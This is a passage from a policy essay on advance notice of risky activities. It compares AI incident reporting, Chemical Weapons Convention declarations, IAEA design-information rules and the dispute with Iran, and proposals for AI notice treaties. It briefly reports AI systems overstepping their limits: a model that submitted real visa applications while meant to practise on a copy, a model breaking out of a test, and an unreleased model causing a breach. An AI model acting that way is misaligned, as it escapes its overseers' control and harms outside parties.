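Anthropic also had a case that was slow to become public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. It disclosed the incident publicly in October, at least a month after the last application.

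The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for telling the government. That same week, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

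### Proposals to change the AI Act

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, wants the Commission to explain how it reads the research exclusion. He told MLex that assessing incidents one by one doesn't provide legal certainty, and that the Act would need an update if the exclusion covers a model that breaks out of a test. He thinks the risk arises once the technology exists, not only when the public can use it. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, went further, saying the Act is plainly not enough to regulate the most advanced models.

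GovAI makes more detailed proposals for both the EU and the American states. It would require developers to report near misses, and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of the most serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would have removed most of the doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. With a short deadline and a clear definition, they could also have produced a warning in late May or early July.

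To require notice of such a research model before it misbehaves, legislators would have to extend Article 52 to models above the threshold that a company intends to keep for itself. Defenders of the research exclusion usually argue that regulators should leave scientists alone until they have a product. This is a good argument for university laboratories, but few of them can afford 10^25 FLOP. Companies would have little extra work, since they already estimate compute for the models they plan to sell. A more serious objection is that the EU would be claiming authority over research done entirely in another country, on a model that no European customer will ever use. The Hugging Face breach showed that an unreleased model can do damage outside the company that made it. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since the company harmed was American.

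## Declaring next year's production under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A government can seek notice of risky work in another country through a treaty under which each state collects information from its own companies and passes it to an international body. The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked this way since 1997. It bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals needed to make them also have peaceful uses, so member states must report what their factories do with these chemicals. Every autumn, states must also declare which plants they expect to exceed set quantities in the coming year.

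Article VI of the treaty (*Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives every member the right to make and use toxic chemicals for purposes that the treaty allows. In exchange, members must declare the relevant chemicals and plants each year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and let its inspectors in. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the quantities and deadlines.

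### The quantities that trigger a declaration

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, according to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, and Schedule 2 lies between Schedules 1 and 3.

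The rules for Schedule 2 chemicals come closest to requiring notice before a threshold is crossed, because an expected crossing creates the same duty to declare as an actual one. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state must declare a site if any plant there made, processed or consumed more than a set quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the previous three years, or "is anticipated to" do so in the next year. The quantity is 1 kg for the chemicals that the treaty marks with an asterisk, 100 kg for the rest of part A of the schedule, and 1 tonne for part B.

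The declaration threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes, according to acts.co.za's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*. Only production counts, either in the previous year or expected in the next.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Its approved production facilities | Sites with a plant above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | Sites with a plant producing more than 30 tonnes |
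| Forecast for the coming year | 90 days before the year begins | 60 days before | 60 days before |
| Plans made later | 180 days before a change to the facility | 5 days before the activity begins | 5 days before the activity begins |
| Which sites inspectors visit | All declared facilities | Those with a plant above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Those above 200 tonnes, chosen at random |

Schedule 2 plants become subject to routine inspection at ten times the quantity that requires a declaration. The OPCW therefore knows about many plants that it cannot routinely inspect, and can see when a plant's quantities are approaching the inspection level.

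### From the factory to The Hague

The treaty binds states, so each state needs a law that makes its companies report. In the United Kingdom, that law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. A national authority within the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero uses a secure online database to collect information from about 350 organisations a year, and sends the country's declarations to the OPCW.

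Suppose a British ink-maker has never used more than 600 kg a year of a certain chemical in part B of Schedule 2. In July 2026 it plans a new product that will use 12 tonnes of it in 2027, at 2 tonnes a month from March to August. The company reports this to the national authority, which must send the forecast to the OPCW by 1 November. If the authority files on 23 September, as it did in 2025, the OPCW receives the forecast 174 days before the plant passes 1 tonne, around 16 March. If the authority waits until the deadline, the OPCW receives it 135 days before.

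The state's forecast must give the plant's owner, address, main activities and production capacity; the chemical's name and registry number; and the amount the plant will use, the months in which it will use it, and the purpose. An OPCW official could use these details to work out what an inspector should expect to find at the site in a given month.

Because 12 tonnes is above the inspection level of 10 tonnes, the OPCW must carry out a first inspection within a year of the first declaration. The state gets at least 48 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival, and they can stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to more. They compare the company's records with the declaration and take samples to check that the site has no undeclared scheduled chemicals. The treaty allows at most two such inspections of a site each year and requires the OPCW to keep their timing unpredictable. If the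 ink-maker had planned to use only 4 tonnes, the state would still have had to declare the plant, but the plant would not have faced routine inspection.

By 30 March 2028 the state must declare how much the plant actually used, and the OPCW can compare that amount with the forecast. Even if the ink-maker drops the product after 2027, the three-year rule keeps the plant in the state's declarations until 2030. But if the managers cancel the plan before it starts, the Schedule 2 rules don't require the state to correct its forecast, and the plant may be missing from the next forecast.

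### A change of plan in May

On 10 May 2027 the ink-maker wins a large order and decides to use the same chemical at a second factory, which has never handled it. The second plant will use 3 tonnes in July and August. Because the company made this plan after the annual declaration, the state must declare the new activity at least five days before it begins, so by 26 June. The plant will pass 1 tonne around 21 July, so the lead time is 25 days.

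The five-day rule closes the gap in the quarterly reporting proposed in the United States, under which a company could have approved a run just after one report and started it before the next. But if the second plant could use a tonne in a day, the OPCW would have less than a week's notice of the crossing. A company could also avoid the longer notice period by delaying its formal decision until after the autumn deadline, but it would gain little, since the first inspection usually follows the start of the activity and the company would still have to account for the chemical afterwards.

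The text is less clear about growth at a plant the state has already declared. If the first factory raised its plan from 12 tonnes to 20, the extra 8 tonnes might or might not count as an activity "additionally planned". An OPCW declarations handbook (2008) provides for separate declarations of such activities, so states at least have a standard way to report the change.

### Longer notice for Schedule 1

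A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, most production must take place at a single small facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. The state may also approve one facility for protective work and others for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, each making up to 10 kg a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for those civilian purposes are exempt from declarations and inspections.

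The state must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts operating, with its exact location and a detailed technical description. A facility due to open on 1 July 2027 must be declared by 2 January. Planned changes to a facility require the same notice. The forecast of each year's production is also due a month earlier than the forecasts for the other schedules.

Besides giving notice, the state must conclude an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections will work before it can open the facility, which brings the arrangement closer to a licence. The long notice period gives both sides time to negotiate and to plan for the monitoring instruments that the treaty requires on site. Nuclear inspectors seek early design information about new facilities for a similar reason. The duty arises from a decision to build or alter a facility, so the state does not have to predict when production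 will pass a given quantity.

### Late and missing declarations

States are fairly punctual with their forecasts. The table combines figures from the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) and *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). It leaves out states that reported having nothing to declare.

| Declaration | States that filed | On time |
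|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for 2026, Schedules 2 and 3 | 37 | 35 (95%) |
| Forecasts for 2026, Schedule 1 | 24 | 21 (88%) |
| Forecasts for 2025, Schedules 2 and 3 | 39 | 37 (95%) |
| Forecasts for 2025, Schedule 1 | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| Past activities in 2024 | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Past activities in 2023 | 88 | 68 (77%) |

The late forecasts for 2026 did little harm, because they all reached the OPCW at least 57 days before the year began. Belgium missed the 1 November deadline for Schedules 2 and 3 by four days, and Türkiye missed it by three. Belgium, Finland and Serbia missed the earlier deadline for Schedule 1, Belgium by 34 days. Reports on past activities can be much later. Half of the 20 states that were late in reporting on 2023 were more than 30 days late. Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

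Only about 40 states have plants that require a forecast, and most of these states have sizeable chemical industries and experienced officials. The reports on past activities also cover imports, exports and ordinary chemical plants, so they involve many smaller governments. Comparing forecasts with reports therefore does not show that states find forecasting easier.

For 2007, 47 states reported late on their past activities, and that November the OPCW's Executive Council asked members to meet their deadlines. The number of late reports stayed above 30 for the next five years, then fell to 8 for 2018 and rose to 20 for 2023. The council's request therefore had no quick effect, though reminders and training from the OPCW's staff may have helped later.

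Missing declarations are harder to count, because the percentages leave out states that never file. By the end of May 2025, the OPCW (2025) had received 83 declarations of activities in 2024 and calculated that 83% of them were on time. Seven more arrived over the following ten months, and the share fell to 77%. During 2024, OPCW staff contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but nothing for 2023, to ask whether they still had anything to declare. Tonga had not yet filed the initial declaration required of every new member.

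A missing forecast is particularly hard to notice because states with nothing to declare don't have to say so, although some do. If a state fails to declare a plant that will pass the threshold quantity for the first time, the OPCW receives no notice of it, just as it would if the state had no such plant, and has no earlier declaration to make it suspicious.

The OPCW's figures show whether states filed their forecasts on time, but not how closely those forecasts matched the quantities their plants went on to use. A state secretly making weapons would presumably leave the plant out of its declarations altogether. Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so the plant would be inspected only if another member suspected it and requested a special inspection under Article IX.

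The forecasts also cover only a small part of the chemical industry. In 2025 only ten British declarations of past activities were for sites above the threshold quantities for the three schedules, nine of them for Schedule 2. Another 66 covered large-scale production of unscheduled organic chemicals, which is reported only after it has happened. Three of the five OPCW inspections in Britain that year were at sites producing these unscheduled chemicals, and none was at a Schedule 2 site. The treaty's drafters evidently thought that only the more dangerous chemicals justified advance notice.

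### Who can see a forecast

The ink-maker's plans would interest its competitors, and other governments might pass them on. The treaty addresses this risk partly through the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which lets the OPCW require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time and efficiently. An OPCW (2008) supplement to the declarations handbook acknowledges that the declaring state also has the final say over how secret the information is and how to deliver it.

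Other members can request a list of declared Schedule 2 sites. They would learn the ink-maker's name and address, its main activities and which chemical it uses, but not the 12 tonnes, the months or the plant's capacity. The OPCW tells the public only which states have filed and when.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires OPCW staff to keep confidential information secret even after they leave. During an inspection, the state may point out and take steps to protect equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection's purpose, but it must still demonstrate that it is complying with the treaty. The ink-maker could reasonably ask inspectors not to read its recipes, though it would have trouble refusing to show how much of the chemical it had bought.

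States can send declarations through an encrypted exchange run by the OPCW, but only 41 states, fewer than half of those that filed, used it for their reports on 2023. The security of a forecast therefore depends partly on how each government chooses to send it.

### What depends on chemistry

Both the company and an inspector can weigh a chemical, and a laboratory can identify it from a sample. An inspector can also check the ink-maker's 12 tonnes against invoices, delivery records and the stock in its tanks. States declare their imports and exports of each Schedule 2 chemical by country, so the OPCW can compare the exporting state's figure with the importing state's.

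Even in chemistry, the measurement needs some interpretation. Ink containing a little of a scheduled chemical generally does not count, unless someone could recover the chemical easily enough, and in large enough amounts, to pose a risk. Member states had to agree on guidelines for deciding this.

The quantities can also stay the same for decades, because a kilogram of a chemical is as toxic next year as it is now. The *Annexure on Chemicals*, published by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), lists criteria for Schedule 1 that refer to lasting properties such as toxicity and chemical structure. The criteria also include how much peaceful use a chemical has, which can change, but usually slowly.

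Making tonnes of a chemical takes vessels, pipes and storage at a fixed address, and the capacity of that equipment limits what a declared plant can produce. A company can't move the work to another country overnight. Inspectors who arrive two days after giving notice will still find the plant, and they can often find traces of what it made last month.

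## Early notice of new nuclear facilities and the dispute with Iran

Nuclear plants do not move and take years to build, so an inspectorate could learn of one long before it operates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons, a system known as safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a forecast every autumn, whereas the IAEA wants notice of each new plant as soon as a state decides to build it. Iran accepted that rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was suspending it. In 2009 Iran disclosed a uranium enrichment plant that, by its own account, it had been building for about two years.

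### From the arrival of uranium to the decision to build

A state's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out general principles, and the state and the agency then settle the details in a document called the Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran's agreement requires the state to provide design information on a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters the facility, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the exact deadline.

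Until 1992, the standard version of Code 3.1 set the deadline at 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. A state that took five years to build a plant could therefore keep it secret for the first four and a half without breaking the rule.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 led to an earlier deadline for reporting new facilities. IAEA inspectors had missed the programme, although some of the work went on in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) traces the failure mainly to the safeguards system, which gave inspectors access to limited points in declared facilities and little information about anything else. An earlier deadline could not have made Iraq disclose the programme, but it would have made any unreported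 nuclear construction site a violation in itself, so whoever found one would not have had to show that uranium was about to arrive.

The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) records that the agency's Board of Governors endorsed new deadlines in February 1992. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), a model text for any state, sets them out in full.

| What the state provides | Deadline under the modified Code 3.1 |
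|---|---|
| Preliminary design information | As soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever is earlier |
| Further design information | As the design develops |
| Questionnaire based on construction plans | 180 days before construction starts |
| Questionnaire on the plant as built | 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives |
| Planned significant changes to a plant | As soon as the state decides to make them |

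The questionnaire on construction plans is a useful backstop. Inspectors may never learn when a government decided to build, but they can often see from satellite images when work began and count back 180 days to find when the questionnaire was due.

The Board's endorsement did not bind any state, so the agency had to amend the Subsidiary Arrangements with each government separately, by an exchange of letters. It did not have to renegotiate the safeguards agreements, because these already called for information as early as possible. A later reform, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors much wider access but required each state to conclude a new legal instrument. Its text was not ready until 1997, and Rosenthal and colleagues count 90 states that had concluded a protocol by March 2009. Acton (2009) reports in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that every non-nuclear-weapon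 state with significant nuclear activities had agreed to the modified Code 3.1 by September of that year.

### Natanz and Iran's acceptance

Iran was slow to agree. In August 2002, the media reported that it was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz. The agency's director general asked Iran's vice-president about the reports in September, but a visit planned for October did not take place until February 2003. Iran then declared two plants for enriching uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The pilot plant was nearly complete. The commercial plant, still under construction, was to use more than 50,000 centrifuges to enrich the uranium.

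The original version of Code 3.1 still applied to Iran, and it required little. Iran expected the commercial plant to start receiving centrifuges in early 2005. Even if uranium had arrived on 1 January of that year, notice would not have been due until 5 July 2004, almost two years after the media reports. But Iran planned to begin tests at the pilot plant in June 2003. If those tests used uranium from the start, notice was due around December 2002, and Iran gave it about two months late.

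Iran agreed to the modified version during the visit and confirmed this in a letter of 26 February 2003. On 5 May it told the agency that it intended to build a research reactor at Arak, with construction starting in 2004, and a fuel plant at Esfahan, to begin operating in 2007. The original version would probably have allowed Iran to wait until 2006 to report the fuel plant. Nobody outside Iran could tell how long before May 2003 it had decided on either project, but the agency heard of both before construction was due to begin.

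### Whether Iran could go back to the old version

The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, after an investigation of more than three years into earlier undeclared activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. On 24 March 2007, the council adopted another resolution against Iran. Five days later, Iran told the agency that it had "suspended" the modified Code 3.1 and would "revert" to the 1976 version.

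Iran argued that its government had accepted the modified version but its parliament had not yet ratified it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007). This argument has some initial appeal, because the change brought a duty forward by years and many governments need their parliament's approval before taking on a larger international obligation.

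Iran sent a letter, and the agency asked it the next day to reconsider. The agency said that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement neither side can modify agreed Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the agreement contains no procedure for suspending them. The agency's model text is consistent with this, since it provides for amendment by an exchange of notes between the government and the agency.

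Acton adds, more damagingly, that Iran's parliament had not ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either. If ratification were necessary, the 1976 version would be as invalid as the one Iran was abandoning. Iran had also accepted other changes without consulting parliament. On 22 March 2007, a week before the suspension, it agreed to a new inspection scheme at Natanz that included unannounced visits. Acton says such improvements required changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements. The agency clearly had the better legal case, though no court has ruled on it.

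The suspension affected inspections within weeks. Iran argued that the agency had no reason to check the design of the Arak reactor because it was still far from receiving nuclear material. The agency answered that Code 3.1 determines when a state must provide design information and does not limit when inspectors may verify it. Iran still kept the inspectors out, so they had to follow construction by satellite.

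### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the agency in a letter that it had decided to build a new pilot enrichment plant, which was already under construction. Four days later the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant to the public, as Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* recounts. The plant, called Fordow, was in a mountain tunnel on a military site near Qom. The timing suggests that Iran knew others had found the plant, although this is not certain.

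Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), they found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges but with none yet installed. The design matched extensive information that several member states had given the agency. Iran said it had brought no nuclear material into the plant and planned to start operating it in 2011.

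President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal", which was correct under the version of Code 3.1 that Iran recognised. In the table, the assumed arrival date for the uranium is 1 January 2011, the earliest date consistent with Iran's plan.

| Version and assumed date of the decision | Notice due | Lead time before the uranium arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, whatever the date | 5 July 2010 | 180 days |
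| Modified version, decision on 31 December 2007 | 31 December 2007 | 1,097 days |
| Modified version, decision on 1 July 2007 | 1 July 2007 | 1,280 days |
| Modified version, decision on 1 July 2006 | 1 July 2006 | 1,645 days |
| Iran's actual letter | 21 September 2009 | 467 days |

Iran's letter was more than nine months early under the original version. Under the modified version, it was 630 days late even if Iran made its decision on the last day of 2007.

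The agency complained that without early information it has less time to plan inspections and less confidence that a state is not building other plants in secret. At Fordow, the loss of confidence seems to have been worse than the loss of time. Inspectors had to ask what else Iran had not told them, but they still had more than a year to prepare before the plant was due to start, and they could photograph its pipes and take samples before any centrifuge arrived.

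The planned power station at Darkhovin shows how much the two versions differ. The agency asked Iran for preliminary design information in December 2007 and received it on 22 September 2009. Construction was due to start in 2011 and commissioning was planned for 2015, so the original version would have let Iran wait until at least mid-2014. The agency considered the information late. Iran said it had provided the information out of a desire to cooperate and had no legal duty to do so.

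### When Iran decided to build Fordow

If Iran decided to build Fordow before 29 March 2007, it violated a rule that it admitted was in force at the time. If it decided later, whether it violated the rule depended on whether the suspension was valid. Iran told the agency that in the second half of 2007 it had assigned the site to its atomic energy organisation and started building the plant.

The agency had reasons to doubt this. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Member states alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* describes renewed activity in an image from 17 June 2007. That date is only two weeks before the period Iran gave, and it falls after the suspension.

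Iran said the tunnel had begun as one of several emergency centres for organisations to use in case of military attack. If so, the earlier digging is not evidence that Iran planned to enrich uranium there. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials also cited the layout. Iran connected centrifuges in groups of 164 at Natanz but planned groups of about 190 at Fordow. The officials said they had changed the number to fit the space, and that this proved the tunnel had not been designed for enrichment.

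The layout is fair evidence that the tunnel came first. However, it does not show when Iran decided to put centrifuges there, because it would look the same if Iran had chosen an existing tunnel in 2006.

A decision to build a new facility is usually easier to date than a decision to convert an existing structure. A state must have decided to build by the time work starts on the foundations, so an image of the foundations gives a latest possible date for the decision. Images of a converted structure may not give such a date, because the visible work may have had another purpose. To date the Fordow decision, the agency had to ask for access to the project manager, the designers and the original engineering drawings, all under Iran's control.

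The agency avoided the problem by arguing from Iran's account. It wrote that even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, notice in September 2009 came too late, because the modified Code 3.1 had never ceased to apply. This was enough to find a violation, but the agency still could not say how long Iran had kept the plant secret.

A decision that has not yet led to any work is even harder to detect. In the October meetings, Iran said that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. This statement did not cover plants it had decided to build but not begun, so on 6 November the agency asked Iran to confirm that it had made no such decision. The Board of Governors repeated the request later that month in a resolution published by the IAEA (2009). Iran had promised to report future facilities in line with its "obligations", but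 it understood these to be its obligations under the 1976 version.

The modified rule therefore gives the agency the most extra time when a state is honest. If a state hides its decision to build, the agency may learn of it only after somebody has seen the construction. A regulator may have similar trouble establishing when a crossing "becomes known" under the AI Act. The rule still helps against a dishonest state, because once inspectors or foreign intelligence services have found a secret nuclear plant under construction, the state cannot claim that notice was not yet due.

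National law can make the date of a decision easier to establish, since a regulator can probably obtain a company's board minutes more easily than the IAEA can obtain a government's records. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require the operator of a converted nuclear facility to send the national regulator preliminary design information as soon as the decision to convert it is made, and fuller information, based on the final design, 200 days before the conversion starts.

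### From the Security Council to the plant at Isfahan

The Board's resolution of November 2009 also urged Iran to apply the modified Code 3.1. In 2010 the Security Council decided that Iran must do so, according to an IAEA report (2011). While that decision was in force, it gave the duty a second legal basis, which did not depend on the 2003 exchange of letters or on Iran's parliament.

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to implement the modified version again. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran, in a statement carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), described the modified version as one of the deal's voluntary transparency measures and said it was entitled to end these when other parties broke their commitments. This argument, unlike the one about ratification, works only if Iran had no such duty before 2015. If the letters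 of 2003 were still binding, as the IAEA maintained in 2009, the duty remained after the deal ended.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran* (2025) reported that Iran replied it would establish a new enrichment facility "in a secure location". Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency the same day, and that inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. This was apparently the plant Iran had just announced. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on the morning of the planned visit, and the inspectors never saw the plant.

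It is unclear whether this declaration was also late. The plan to inspect within a day suggests there was already something to see, so Iran had probably chosen the site some time before. But it might have picked an existing building only recently, as it claimed to have done at Fordow.

The declaration was also of little use. Seventeen months later, the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The modified Code 3.1 requires preliminary design information, and inspectors can learn almost nothing about a plant's design from the name of a city. In February 2026 the agency asked to verify the design on site. Iran refused, saying the plant had come under unlawful military attack, according to a Persian text of the agency's November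 report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

By then the dispute extended well beyond Code 3.1. In July 2025 Iran's president had signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The director general answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency had said something similar about the Subsidiary Arrangements in 2007. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that in September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

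Iran now says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens its nuclear sites, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. It gave a similar reason for building Fordow, which it described as a backup in case Natanz was attacked. The bombing has strengthened this objection to early notice, because a state that reports where it will build may help an enemy choose targets. But secrecy did not keep Fordow hidden, since foreign governments obtained its design without any notice from Iran. The IAEA's model text also lets inspectors examine design information on the state's own premises, so sensitive drawings need not leave the country, though inspectors still need to know a plant's location to visit it.

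## How advance notice could become a treaty obligation for AI

Iran and the IAEA disagreed about when Iran had to declare its plants, but both accepted that it had to. In AI, as of late November 2026, no government appears to have promised another government or an international body that it will declare a large training run before it starts. The United States and China have come closest, with an agreement to talk about incidents.

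### The US–China channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed at a summit in Washington to continue it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both texts provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

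These texts oblige each side to attend one more meeting and help set up a channel, but not to report anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notifications each side would give. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of "threats". That word could cover a model that nobody has trained yet, but neither official text uses it.

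In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that Chinese negotiators said time had been very short in September and that China and the United States planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary lists what the two sides should settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to notify. They would have to settle the same questions to create a duty of advance notice. The commentary also calls for a shared definition of "major risk", without which the two countries could not agree on a capability threshold.

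It is unclear whether the November round took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen the week before. Before that trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Afterwards he reported instead that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

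Talks about testing before release could lead to a form of advance notice. Three days before the planned meeting, Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the US-China AI dialogue should next consider what developers must do before they release a system. Authorities would usually still receive such notice after the model had crossed the regulatory threshold.

Other international commitments add little. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to manage the risks of AI systems and to report periodically on how they apply the convention, but it largely exempts research and does not oblige parties to cover national security. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to define thresholds for severe risk and to share some details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. These promises are voluntary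 and do not require notice of individual training runs. The EU is a partial exception, because its members have by treaty given the Commission the power to receive Article 52 notices directly from companies. The AI Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so the Commission could probably pass notices on to those regulators.

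### Three proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to declare it to a new technical body and submit the training code and an estimate of the compute. The body could refuse or halt the run.

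This is a ban combined with a licence, and the declaration is in effect an application for that licence. Heron, at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be at 26 times the limit. The declaration threshold is also very low. At the speed and price assumed for Heron's chips, 10^22 FLOP takes about 5,600 chip-hours and costs about $10,000, so university laboratories would have to declare many of their experiments. A low limit makes sense for an agreement that aims to keep every model well short of danger, but an authority that only wanted warning of the most advanced models would receive more declarations than it could handle.

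Scher and colleagues would back up declarations with monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the coalition monitors. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could hardly break the ban. If monitoring or intelligence pointed to a secret run, members could demand an inspection. As a last resort, they could take "protective actions", including sabotage and military force against the facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

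*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much looser arrangement, in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of companies or training runs. It would check whether each country's regulator applied agreed standards, as aviation bodies audit national aviation authorities. Developers would report to their own country's regulator, and the treaty would set no compute threshold. Countries could refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting chips to it. An undeclared training run would therefore count against the country whose regulator missed or allowed it. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

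As a first step, Belfield proposes that companies notify their own governments of training runs. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national rules. He would back the agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| | Scher and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Declaration from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | None fixed in advance | Compute thresholds in national law |
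| Notice before training | Code and compute estimate | Whatever the national regulator requires | Notice to the government, later risk assessments and preapproval |
| Who receives it | The coalition's technical body | The national regulator | The national regulator, monitored by an international agency |
| Response to an undeclared run | Inspection, then measures up to military force | Loss of certification and trade restrictions | National penalties, backed by controls on chips |

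None of these is close to adoption. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But according to Mint, Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, so his position may be less fixed than the speech suggests.

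A bare exchange of notices seems more achievable, since it requires neither a ban nor an agency with power over companies. Rival states have also agreed to one before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement took effect the day it was signed and did not limit how many missiles either side could launch.

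### From the company to its government

A government can declare a model under a treaty only if it knows about the model, so it would need a domestic law requiring developers to notify it in advance. The United States would first need a rule like the one the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024. China requires many providers of generative AI to file their systems with regulators before offering them to the public, but that is too late for advance notice. The EU already has the necessary law for models intended for its market.

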